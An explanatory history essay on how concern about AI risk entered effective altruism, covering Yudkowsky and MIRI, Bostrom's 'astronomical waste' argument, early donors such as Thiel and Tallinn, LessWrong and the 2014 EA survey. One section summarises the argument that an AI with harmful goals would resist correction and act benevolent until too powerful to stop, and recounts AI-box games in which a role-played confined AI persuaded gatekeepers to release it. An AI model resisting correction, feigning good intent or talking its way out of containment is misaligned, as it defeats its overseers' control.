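# How AI risk entered effective altruism before the large grants: Yudkowsky, MIRI, Bostrom and the early donors

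## Who was warning about AI before effective altruism had a name?

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and many people now associate it closely with concern about the risks of advanced AI. They disagree about whether its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, introduced that concern or the movement already had it.

Effective altruism got its name between about 2011 and 2013. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded GiveWell in 2007 to evaluate charities, and it became known for recommending ones that work in global health. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made AI safety a focus area only in 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*.

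By 2016 another set of people had been arguing about superintelligent machines for more than fifteen years. Many of them belonged to the rationalist community, a loose group that formed around the blog Overcoming Bias (2006) and the forum LessWrong (2009) to study clear reasoning. The Singularity Institute, founded seven years before GiveWell and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was the central organisation in the argument.

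### An institute for building superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. The "singularity" is the point at which machines smarter than people begin to drive technological change. People now remember the institute for its warnings about AI, but it began as a project to build the kind of AI it warned about. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reproduces its first entry on Form 990, the yearly tax return on which American charities state their purpose: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

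Yudkowsky had wanted to build a superintelligence for years, at first without specifying that it be "Friendly". In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructed the argument he had held in 1997. He had reasoned that life either has meaning or has none. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, and that case drops out of any calculation that weighs outcomes by their value and probability, so one may act as if life has meaning. Humans have failed for 2,500 years to work out what that meaning is, so the right thing to do is build a mind that can. By this reasoning, anyone who objected that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity had to hold either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was. Yudkowsky did not notice at the time that the argument assumes any mind that works out what is right will feel bound to do it.

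In 2000, a small worry about fairness gave Yudkowsky his first doubt about rushing to build superintelligence. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he recalled wondering whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, presumably would, and Yudkowsky did not want to take Atkins's money for a project Atkins might regret. He began to work out how to write a fallback morality into a machine, though he still thought of it as insurance. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he described his strategy up to 2000 as getting "any superintelligence, as fast as possible", and admitted that in 2001 he had merely added a contingency plan and still meant to start coding once the money came in.

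Yudkowsky gave up the assumption itself around late 2002. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and an unfinished science-fiction story gave him another case, a physical device that forces particular outcomes without thinking. He wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that all three squeeze the future into a narrow region of what is possible, and he called such a thing an optimization process. An artificial one needs a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function, which ranks those outcomes. With a different ranking, the same system would pursue different outcomes, and no part of it checks whether they are good. Looking back at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have killed everyone and converted whatever it could reach into something like generic tools. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that he therefore decided he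 had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code.

Yudkowsky wrote these recollections in September 2008 to draw lessons for his readers from his own past, and he conceded that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. One commenter who remembered the period placed most of it about a year earlier. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had already written that failure could do arbitrarily large harm and that the future of humanity was at stake. Yet he attributed the now-familiar disaster, in which an AI told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into computing hardware, to an imagined sceptic, and he promised to show that such scenarios came mostly from reading human psychology into machines. In 2001, then, he took the danger seriously but did not yet think of it as the default outcome, which fits his later account fairly well.

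The institute's tax returns took about eight years to fully reflect Yudkowsky's change of mind. The institute kept its original stated purpose through 2006. In 2007 it changed the purpose to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" artificial general intelligence (AI with a broad range of abilities) and fostering a research community around it. It still planned to build AI, and that year Ben Goertzel became director of research. He went on to lead OpenCog, an open-source attempt at a general AI that the institute helped to fund. By 2010 the institute had turned away from OpenCog and Goertzel had stepped down. The purpose filed that year was to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI and otherwise to "improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances", as Timelines records.

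### Why the goals have to come first

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) set out the institute's mature argument in a few pages. It starts from the claim that machines can exceed human ability. They wrote that evolution did not optimise people for intelligence, and that humans are only the first species able to produce a technological civilisation, and possibly the dumbest that could. Yudkowsky had already argued in 2001 that transistors run far faster than neurons and that an AI can acquire more hardware.

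Such a machine may then improve itself quickly, because it can do AI research better than people can, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Progress could also slow as the easy gains run out. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected it to be fast anyway, partly because they thought software was the bottleneck. By the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be more than enough computers to run many fast copies of it.

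This was the most disputed part of the case, even among friends. The economist Robin Hanson debated it with Yudkowsky in blog posts in November and December 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson expected many projects to build on one another's advances, which would leave no single system far ahead of the rest. The disagreement matters because people can find and correct bad goals in weak systems if improvement is gradual and widely shared, but may get only one attempt if it is sudden.

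The machine's goals need not match ours. The institute took care to distinguish this concern from films about robot rebellions. Human survival uses up energy and matter, which a system pursuing almost any other aim could put to another use. Yudkowsky's best-known line, quoted in the later post *But why would the AI kill us?*, is that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else."

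Good training data does not guarantee a good goal either. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagined showing an AI pictures of smiles as examples of what to aim for, and pictures of frowns, cats and cars as examples of what to avoid. A vast number of rules fit those pictures equally well. The programmers want the AI to aim for human happiness, and the rule it learns may match that intention while it is weak. Once it can build things at molecular scale, it can create cases the examples never covered, such as a microscopic smiley face.

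The institute concluded from this that designers must get an AI's goals right beforehand, because a capable agent has reason to resist later corrections. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he does not now want people to die. An AI with harmful goals would likewise refuse to have them changed, and might act benevolent until it was too powerful to stop. They also found hope in this, since an AI that began with good goals would try to keep them through every rewrite of its own code.

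Between March 2002 and August 2005, Yudkowsky ran a rough test of whether people could control an AI simply by confining it. He played a confined AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and the gatekeeper let him out in all three sessions that Timelines lists for those years. Three games with willing opponents are weak evidence about superintelligence, but they do count against being sure that no argument could persuade a gatekeeper.

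According to the paper, nobody in 2010 knew how to build a human-level AI, so nobody could be confident of seeing one within a few decades, and nobody could rule it out. The paper gave no date for any of this and no probability for the catastrophe.

Much of the argument was older than the institute. Yudkowsky and colleagues credited the "intelligence explosion" to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described a machine able to design better machines. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted in Timelines. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had warned in 1960 about machines that pursue their given objectives in ways people did not foresee. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the singularity in 1993, and in April 2000, three months before the institute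 existed, the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read essay in *Wired* on the dangers of new technologies. Joy wanted restrictions, while Yudkowsky treated the danger as a technical problem that a small group could start on at once, and he had an organisation that took donations for that work.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

None of this gave donors a way to compare AI with malaria. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom provided one in *Astronomical waste* (2003), a paper mostly about space. He asked how much is lost by delaying the technology that would let people settle other star systems, and compared that with the loss from never settling them.

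Bostrom supposed that an average star could support about 10 billion people, and that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10 trillion stars, enough for 10^23 people at any one time. If each lives a century, a year's delay loses about 10^21 lives. Although this seems to favour speed overwhelmingly, extinction would lose far more, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. Over just one billion years, the total at stake is 10^30 lives, and one per cent of that is 10^28, as many as ten million years of delay would lose. Bostrom's own figure is that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The comparison depends only on the length of the future because the population estimate cancels out, so a reader who thinks that estimate absurdly high gets the same answer.

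Bostrom therefore concluded that standard utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should "focus all their efforts" on making it likelier that colonisation happens eventually. He thought that a modified version of this conclusion applied to utilitarians who care only about people who exist or will exist anyway, and that some mixed ethical views led to much the same conclusion. Someone who sees no loss in happy people never being born can reject the large number. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry collects several later writers who use the phrase for extinction, whereas Bostrom coined it for delay.

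Bostrom's paper applies to any extinction risk, including an asteroid as much as AI. Yudkowsky describes a particular way for the future to go wrong and proposes work that might prevent it, but he doesn't compare that work with other causes. Together, their arguments bear on where to donate. Suppose a million dollars given to a health charity saves 200 lives. With 10^30 lives at stake, the same gift to AI research does as much good, in expectation, if it lowers the probability of extinction by two parts in 10^28. Almost any guess at the effect of the research will be larger than that. But nobody can measure a change so small, or show that the gift didn't slightly raise the risk instead.

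In June 2007, the same year GiveWell was founded and some years before effective altruism had a name, the blogger Peter (2007) summarised Bostrom's argument in a blog post titled *Astronomical Waste*. He took Bostrom to have shown that under most reasonable ethical systems, philanthropy should go mainly to preventing the extinction of intelligent life. Somebody must have added the post's "effective altruism" tag years later.

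The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005 under Bostrom's direction and closed in 2024. Unlike the Singularity Institute, it gave the study of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, a base at a university. The two groups were close. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), for which Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a chapter on AI, and Hanson was a research associate at FHI.

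### From a mailing list to a recruiting ground

The early discussion took place on SL4, a mailing list that began in February 2000, some months before the institute was founded. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the most startling level on Yudkowsky's scale of ideas about the future. Critics used the list too. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, faulted the institute for ignoring politics and for dismissing government regulation as unworkable, and Yudkowsky (2003) replied on the list within a day.

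SL4 reached people who already cared about such things, but Yudkowsky needed a wider audience. In April 2003, soon after deciding he was not ready to write code, he told the list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality, according to Timelines. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006; the Wikipedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* names FHI as its sponsor. On the blog, Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of posts on probability, bias, evolution, ethics and AI that included accounts of his own mistakes and was, in effect, the book he had promised. In February 2009 he used the posts to seed a new community site, LessWrong, and he finished the Sequences that April.

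People could read LessWrong for the psychology of bias without caring about AI, but the institute (SIAI) also valued the site for its own work. Its review of 2009, quoted in Timelines, said the site taught the habits of thought needed for "optimal philanthropy" as well as for Friendly AI, and called it "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". Many participants in the institute's new Visiting Fellows programme had first heard of the institute there, according to the review. When the institute advertised for more fellows in December 2009, it included writing good LessWrong posts among the projects they could work on. In reply to that call on LessWrong, an eighteen-year-old who had left high school wrote of slowly realising that people there were treating existential risk as "a Real Problem", and asked what skills to learn.

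This was a slow way to find researchers, though it found supporters more easily. In February 2011 the institute's staff were still telling GiveWell (2011) that outreach was groundwork for a Friendly AI team they hoped to build. Later that year a LessWrong reader with no tie to the institute examined its tax filings, published the results as *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), and decided to give more than he had pledged. He found that Peter Thiel and a few others had supplied most of the money, although he had expected a broad base of small donors.

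## Who paid for this work before 2015, and why?

Thiel's money reached the institute more than five years after it opened. He had co-founded the payments company PayPal and invested early in Facebook. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, he offered to match gifts to the institute up to $100,000, and donors gave enough to use the full amount. He joined the institute's Board of Advisors six days before the offer closed. Timelines dates his role as a major funder from this offer to 2015.

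By 2010 Thiel was paying for a large part of the institute's work. In February 2011 its staff told GiveWell that it spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year. Thiel had given $250,000 of that income, or roughly 36 to 50 per cent. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, said by email that gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794. According to Timelines, two people who had worked for the institute stole $118,803 in 2009, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts.

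### What Thiel thought he was funding

In 2006 the institute was trying both to build AI and to make it safe, so Thiel could have been paying for either. In May 2007 he backed a second matching challenge, this time for $400,000, to fund research towards "safe, stable self-improving systems", as Boing Boing reported in *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007). In the appeal, which Fight Aging! reproduced in *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, the institute predicted that humanity would probably create a powerful AI in the coming decades and promised to confront "the opportunity and the risk".

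Thiel seems to have cared more about the opportunity in AI than the danger. Cato Unbound, a libertarian online journal, described him as a supporter of the institute, "which promotes the development of artificial intelligence", and did not mention any danger. Contributors often write their own biographies, so this description may be his.

Thiel's other gifts also make the Singularity Institute look like one of several bets on faster technological progress, and not the largest. In September 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to anti-ageing research, thirty-five times his matching offer of the previous winter. In 2008 he pledged $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to found self-governing communities at sea. At a later event called "Breakthrough Philanthropy" he offered to match his guests' gifts to eight groups, up to $1,000 per guest for each group. The eight included the Singularity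 Institute, the Seasteading Institute, the X Prize Foundation and the SENS Foundation, which works on ageing. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* gives a guess of 200 guests. If that is right, the Singularity Institute could have received at most $200,000 of Thiel's money that night. In a talk around the start of 2023, Thiel recalled that when he first got involved, people thought AI was somewhat dangerous but still told a broadly utopian story about it.

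Thiel also hosted a party for about a hundred guests at his San Francisco house to open the second Singularity Summit in September 2007, according to Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*. The Summit was the institute's public conference on the future of AI. The first took place at Stanford in May 2006, three months after Thiel became an adviser, and the institute ran one every year until 2012.

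Thiel also had some contact with effective altruism. He was one of four keynote speakers at the Effective Altruism Summit of 2013, with the philosopher Peter Singer, Tallinn and Karnofsky, and he gave the keynote in 2014. Leverage Research, another nonprofit he funded, was a main sponsor of both events. By then he had been giving to the Singularity Institute for more than seven years, so effective altruism cannot have led him to start.

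His gifts to the institute stopped by about 2015. People in the movement have attributed this to a disagreement over how advanced AI would affect the long-term future. That is their explanation, not his, but it fits what he has said since. In August 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he thought effective altruists were winning the argument about AI, and he was unhappy about where it led. In September 2025 he opened a San Francisco lecture series by describing the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". His examples were "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, according to recordings that SpaceDaily quoted.

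Thiel has since put the argument in print, in an essay written with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal *First Things*. As Lichtenberg (2026) described it in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, they argue that the Antichrist would come as a benevolent administrator who uses existential risk to justify sweeping powers. In Thiel's scheme, AI safety researchers are "legionnaires" who unknowingly help to build the treaties and regulators such a ruler would need. Lichtenberg noted that this villain closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses.

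Thiel and the institute both changed their positions. In 2006 the institute was planning to build a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky now wants to stop anyone from building one. If Thiel had hoped his money would influence the institute's opinions, he had very little success.

### Tallinn looks for a rebuttal

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, found Yudkowsky's posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2009. He was persuaded by the argument that an AI able to improve its own design could quickly get out of control. He has said that he looks for flaws in an argument the way he would look for bugs in a program.

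The institute's staff told GiveWell that Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good intellectual rebuttal. He found none and became a donor. This was a weak test, because Tallinn said the AI developers he talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem, and people who have never considered an argument are unlikely to have a rebuttal ready. Still, the search shows that he made up his mind about the idea before he donated.

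From 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched every dollar given to the Singularity Institute, up to $125,000. Tallinn said in 2011 that the institute was the first group to bring the problem of AI risk to his attention, and he called pointing it out the institute's most important contribution "by far". *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) instead traces his worry to his early investment in the AI company DeepMind, but Tallinn's 2011 account contradicts this and is much closer to the events.

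Tallinn told Karnofsky this in a phone call on 10 May 2011. Karnofsky had told the institute in February that a conversation with Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind. Both men edited the published notes, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call.

Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. He compared his position to having a terminal disease. It might be too early to build safety tools, he argued, but doing nothing was much worse. Karnofsky compared building such tools in 2011 to designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet.

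Karnofsky expected that in any field, including the study of intelligence itself, people working with computers would surpass unaided people before a computer did so alone. Such teams would have far better tools than the institute had in 2011 and could probably redo its work quickly. Or one of them might use a computer to gain control of some very powerful technology, which would also make the institute's work irrelevant. Tallinn agreed that this could happen, but he had already allowed for it, and his estimate for this century was still in double digits. He suggested that they spend a day or so going through the evidence behind their estimates.

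Tallinn had compared their situation to trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei's doubt was more basic. He replied that there might be no bomb, or one that looked nothing like what they imagined, and that the actions they thought of as defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He found the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that he thought probably neither would apply to what happened. Karnofsky was willing to suppose there was a bomb, but he thought people who knew nothing about bombs should work on other important problems, since they had little to offer a bomb squad that might or might not be coming.

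Karnofsky and Tallinn also disagreed about the institute's team. Karnofsky saw few technical credentials, and suggested that people with real insight into AI should be able to produce something marketable along the way, such as speech recognition software. Tallinn thought this was like requiring a cure for a fatal disease to have some other use. As a programmer, he vouched for the staff's intelligence. He counted between two and five safety-conscious groups of this kind in the world. But he also said the institute seemed to have enough money for its work at the time.

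Karnofsky and Tallinn continued by email into June, mostly discussing whether an AI could simply give advice, as Google Maps does. Karnofsky repeated this objection in a critique of the institute the following year. Tallinn pointed out that their exchange was the sort of work the institute did. Karnofsky answered that the institute had picked "a particularly unhelpful subset" of that work. He said he would change his mind if the arguments themselves persuaded him, or if he saw broad agreement among people who ought to know better than he did.

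Tallinn's support did influence other people. He later described lending his reputation to arguments he believed, so that people who would otherwise have dismissed them might listen. The philosopher Huw Price, with whom he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, had heard the arguments many times and began to take them seriously because Tallinn, a practical software man, did. The institute also used its donors to gain credibility. When Karnofsky complained in February 2011 that few impressive people endorsed it, the staff named Thiel and Tallinn. Citing Tallinn was slightly circular, because the institute had itself persuaded him.

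Tallinn also gave to Bostrom's institute, FHI. Kahn names Tallinn and Elon Musk among its funders, though Musk did not make his large gift to AI safety until 2015.

### What the money bought

At February 2011 rates, four salaries and the Visiting Fellows programme took about four-fifths of the institute's budget. Yudkowsky earned $80,000 a year and the institute's president, Michael Vassar, $60,000. Willey earned about $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. The fellows programme cost $15,000 a month, including room and board for everyone and $1,500 a month for a few. The Summits brought in slightly more than they cost. The staff had no immediate plans for more money, but they thought a serious attempt to build Friendly AI might one day need several million dollars a year.

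*The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, an appeal from mid-2011, listed what the institute had done since the start of 2010. The institute had published seven research papers, held a "Rationality Minicamp" and added Summits in Australia and Salt Lake City. It had also helped the philosopher David Chalmers with a paper on the singularity, which prompted an entire issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. This was a respectable amount of writing and discussion for about half a million dollars a year, but not yet much research on how to make an AI safe.

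Many ordinary readers helped pay for it. Thiel's first $100,000 was part of a matching challenge that required other donors to give the same amount. Some later donors first heard of the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing online in February 2010. According to Timelines, they included several of the larger donors.

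MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, gives a total of 4,872 contributors over MIRI's history. It names only those who gave at least $5,000 and wanted recognition, fewer than 200 donors. About 130 of them gave less than $50,000 each, for a total of about $2.3 million. They include the blogger Scott Siskind, who gave $45,500, and Nate Soares, who gave $33,230 and became MIRI's executive director in 2015. The Thiel Foundation gave $1,627,000.

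Open Philanthropy gave a total of $15,925,143, nearly ten times as much as Thiel. That would have covered more than thirty years of the institute's costs at its 2011 rate of spending.

These are lifetime totals, so they are a poor guide to who mattered before 2015. For anyone who has given in the past five years, MIRI also counts the matching funds their gifts brought in. Tallinn's total of $1,631,447 is almost the same as Thiel's, but it includes later gifts, and Tallinn said in 2018 that he had only recently begun to give on a larger scale. By then he was arranging some of his giving through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which MIRI lists separately at $1,101,000. Thiel's total is easier to interpret because his support had ended by about 2015. It averages roughly $180,000 a year over nine years.

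### Were rich technologists behind the idea from the start?

Thiel and Tallinn probably didn't prompt this work, because it began before they gave money. Yudkowsky wrote his first essay on the singularity in November 1996, when he was seventeen, and published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste followed in 2003. Thiel made his first matching offer in December 2005, and Tallinn became a donor only after reading Yudkowsky. The institute's move from Atlanta to the Bay Area in February 2005, ten months before Thiel's offer, suggests that it went looking for donors like him.

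Brian Atkins is a better case for the objection, since he co-founded the institute and funded it from the beginning. But in 2000 he was funding a project to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. Atkins did figure in Yudkowsky's first doubts, though Yudkowsky says he was guessing at what Atkins wanted, not following his instructions.

It is more plausible that the donors decided which ideas survived. Thiel provided up to half of the institute's income, so it might have shrunk or closed if he had lost interest, and Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences after Thiel began funding it. Without Thiel, there might have been no Summits and a much smaller LessWrong. But there is little sign that he steered the work. By 2010, while he was still giving it $250,000 a year, the institute had turned away from Goertzel's OpenCog project and added human survival to its stated purpose. It still hoped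 to build a Friendly AI, but it was moving towards the worries about AI that Thiel now attacks.

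## How did AI risk become an effective altruist cause?

Donations from Thiel and Tallinn kept the Singularity Institute running, but they didn't get people who cared most about malaria interested in AI risk. Between 2008 and 2013, the institute's supporters met such people and became part of the same movement.

Anthis (2022), in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, counted four communities that came together in those years. The oldest was the Singularity Institute and LessWrong. Another was GiveWell, and a third was Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians that Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper opened in 2008. The fourth was at Oxford, where the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledged a tenth of their income to fight global poverty. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, was founded at Oxford in 2011.

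Kaufman (2023) judged in *When Did EA Start?* that the effective altruism movement did not exist at the start of 2008 but did by 2012. The Oxford group settled on the term "effective altruism" in December 2011, when it was naming its umbrella organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism. People in Yudkowsky's circle had already used the phrase. The SL4 wiki had an "EffectiveAltruism" entry in 2003, and Yudkowsky used "effective altruist" in a 2007 post. Kaufman considers the overlap a coincidence.

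### People who belonged to several groups

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the institute's 2010 paper, was commenting on GiveWell's blog by December 2007, in GiveWell's first year. He also posted on Felicifia, a forum where people discussed how a utilitarian should live, as did Ord and MacAskill. In January 2010 Anthis, who was still at high school, asked its users which careers would do the most good. They suggested earning money to give away, working directly on a problem, or building a movement.

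Nick Beckstead had ties to even more of the groups. As a graduate student in philosophy at Rutgers, he co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can and pledged to give half of his after-tax income to fighting poverty until he retired, according to the EA Forum. He also worked for a summer at GiveWell, joined the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism and became a research fellow at Bostrom's FHI. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, listed these positions when he interviewed Beckstead for *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013).

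In *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism*, Jonah Sinick wrote that his high school friend Dario Amodei introduced him to utilitarianism and, in 2009, pointed him to GiveWell, where he became an analyst in 2012. He met Beckstead, Shulman and Muehlhauser through LessWrong, and found it "genuinely unclear" whether he would have got to know them if Yudkowsky had not started the site.

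### A contest on LessWrong

Charity was a minor subject on LessWrong at first. A commenter on Kaufman's post pointed out that the institute's Anna Salamon was still explaining GiveWell to Yudkowsky in early 2009. Late in 2010, the user Roko Mijic had a friend who was thinking of leaving management consultancy for eco-tourism to make the world a better place. Mijic wanted to send him an article on choosing more carefully, but thought LessWrong had no good one. In his call for entries (2010), he asked for fewer than 1,800 words without the site's jargon, and another user offered a $100 prize.

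On 12 December, in *$100 for the best article on efficient charty* [sic] (2010), Mijic named Sinick and the blogger Scott Alexander joint winners. Sinick disclosed in his entry, *Efficient Charity* (2010), that he had volunteered for GiveWell. Alexander had entered anonymously. A third entrant had copied Giving What We Can's appeal, reasoning that its members would welcome the publicity.

In *Efficient Charity*, Alexander (2010) compared a donor to an Arctic explorer who cannot afford everything in the shop and will die if he buys the wrong things. He wrote that 11,000 British donors gave £550,000 to keep a painting in a museum, when the same money spent on sanitation in African villages could have saved about 1,200 lives. Citing GiveWell, he wrote that saving a child from malaria costs $500 with bed nets and $5,000 with drugs. He concluded that there is only one best charity, the one that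 helps people most per dollar, and sent his readers to GiveWell to find it.

The essay did not mention the dangers of AI, but some readers extended its reasoning in that direction. One commenter argued that a person who cared only about altruism should pay $10,000 for a 0.01 per cent chance of curing all of Africa's problems. Anyone who accepts that bet already accepts much of the reasoning for giving to the Singularity Institute, and needs only to be persuaded about the odds and the stakes.

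Alexander's essay became part of the movement's standard reading. The Centre for Effective Altruism reprinted it in *The Effective Altruism Handbook* (Carey, 2015), along with essays by Peter Singer, MacAskill and Yudkowsky.

Karnofsky joined the discussion on LessWrong, describing himself as a frequent reader. He said that GiveWell was better known there than in most places, and he credited five people for this, including Shulman, Salamon and Michael Vassar, the president of the Singularity Institute. People at the institute were therefore promoting GiveWell even though it did not recommend their organization.

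### GiveWell's readers ask about AI

In *Singularity Summit*, a GiveWell blog post from June 2010, Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell's followers had asked "several times" for his view of the institute. He thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think the institute was a good place to donate. He was interested in the institute's community because many of its members thought analytically about how to do as much good as possible. Two years later, he described the institute as a charity GiveWell had been "repeatedly asked to evaluate".

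The comments under the 2010 post contain an early debate about whether such people should support work on AI risk. Paul Crowley, a reader, asked whether any charity helping people alive today could compete with one that cut existential risk even slightly. Karnofsky agreed with the statement "if taken literally", but he was not convinced that any project he had heard of would reduce the risk by a meaningful amount. He was bothered that the arguments would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposals or the people involved. He also worried about Pascal's mugging, in which a huge claimed payoff persuades someone to act even though its probability is tiny and cannot be estimated.

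Beckstead answered with an analogy to voting. In some swing states, one vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and few people would call voting a Pascal's mugging. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save 70 million lives in expectation, counting only people already alive, so he considered such a cut more important than a good election result. A 1 in 10 million chance of making that cut is equivalent to lowering the risk by one in a billion. Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could lower it by that much.

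A one-in-a-billion chance of saving the world's seven billion people is worth seven lives on average. At Alexander's price of $500 per life, bed nets would save seven children for $3,500, far less than a lifetime's donations. Beckstead argued only that donating for such a small chance need not be a mugging, and he allowed that other things might do more good. To show that it does more good than bed nets, he would have had to count people who do not exist yet.

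Karnofsky replied that he did not object to small probabilities as such. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the estimate, but he had no estimate he trusted of the institute's chance of success. Beckstead suggested that a person can be confident a probability is above some low threshold without knowing exactly what it is. Karnofsky said he could not comfortably put the institute's chance above any threshold at all.

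### The summit and the four focus areas

By 2013 Muehlhauser was presenting MIRI's work as a form of effective altruism. On MIRI's blog that June, he sketched an argument that Beckstead had helped him formalise, though Beckstead did not necessarily endorse it. In this argument, the future of humanity is, to a first approximation, all that matters, and it depends far more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else. There is therefore a strong presumption in favour of any project that improves that development. Friendly AI research is the most promising such project, so the presumption applies to it.

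Muehlhauser thought the claim about Friendly AI research was the most doubtful and the least studied. He suggested that better forecasting, research on strategy, or spreading effective altruism might do more good.

A few weeks later Leverage Research hosted the first Effective Altruism Summit. Representatives of GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, MIRI and an animal charity evaluator came, among others. In *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (2013), which he posted under the name lukeprog, Muehlhauser wrote that all the movement's major strands had gathered in one place at last. He listed its main causes roughly by how large and visible they were:

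1. poverty reduction
2. "meta" effective altruism, meaning work to strengthen the movement itself
3. the far future
4. animal suffering

He named two organisations, FHI and MIRI, under the far future. He called FHI the movement's primary hub for research on existential risk and noted that MIRI ran LessWrong, "where much of today's EA analysis and discussion occurs".

Muehlhauser ran MIRI, so he had an interest in including it. But his ranking is fairly believable, because he put MIRI's cause third and reported that Karnofsky and others thought work on nearer goals might be the better way to help the far future. His choice of what to include is more questionable. He left out environmentalism partly because the people he did list "tend to have influenced each other", which describes a social circle but is a weaker reason to think its members had found the best causes.

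The list quickly became a standard description of the movement. An analysis of the movement's 2014 survey cited the list as a reason to expect a roughly even split among the four causes. In 2022 one reader complained that the post had helped make these look like the only causes.

### What the members supported in 2014

*The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, analysed the answers of 813 people who described themselves as effective altruists. It opened in May 2014, about two years before Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area. Respondents had most often first heard of the movement through LessWrong (255 people, or 31 per cent), followed by friends (119). Only 39 named GiveWell.

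Respondents could support as many causes as they liked. Poverty had 579 supporters and AI risk had 332, while 441 people chose at least one of AI risk, other existential risks and the far future. Respondents were not asked to rank the causes, so these figures do not show how many put AI first. Environmentalism had 317 supporters, almost as many as AI risk, although Muehlhauser had known of few effective altruists who thought it the most important cause, so choosing a cause evidently did not require much commitment to it.

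Donating to a cause is a harder test of support than saying one supports it. Poverty had 1.7 times as many supporters as AI risk, but the Against Malaria Foundation had 2.7 times as many donors as MIRI, with 211 respondents giving to the former and 77 to the latter. Still, MIRI had more donors than any other charity except the three that GiveWell recommended.

The survey probably over-represented LessWrong readers. Its organisers posted it on LessWrong and sent it to MIRI's mailing list, among others, but could not get GiveWell or the Centre for Effective Altruism to share it. At least 288 of the 813 respondents arrived through the LessWrong link. The true share who first heard of the movement through LessWrong may well have been below 31 per cent. It was probably still large, because LessWrong ranked second to the Centre for Effective Altruism when 80,000 Hours surveyed its own members.

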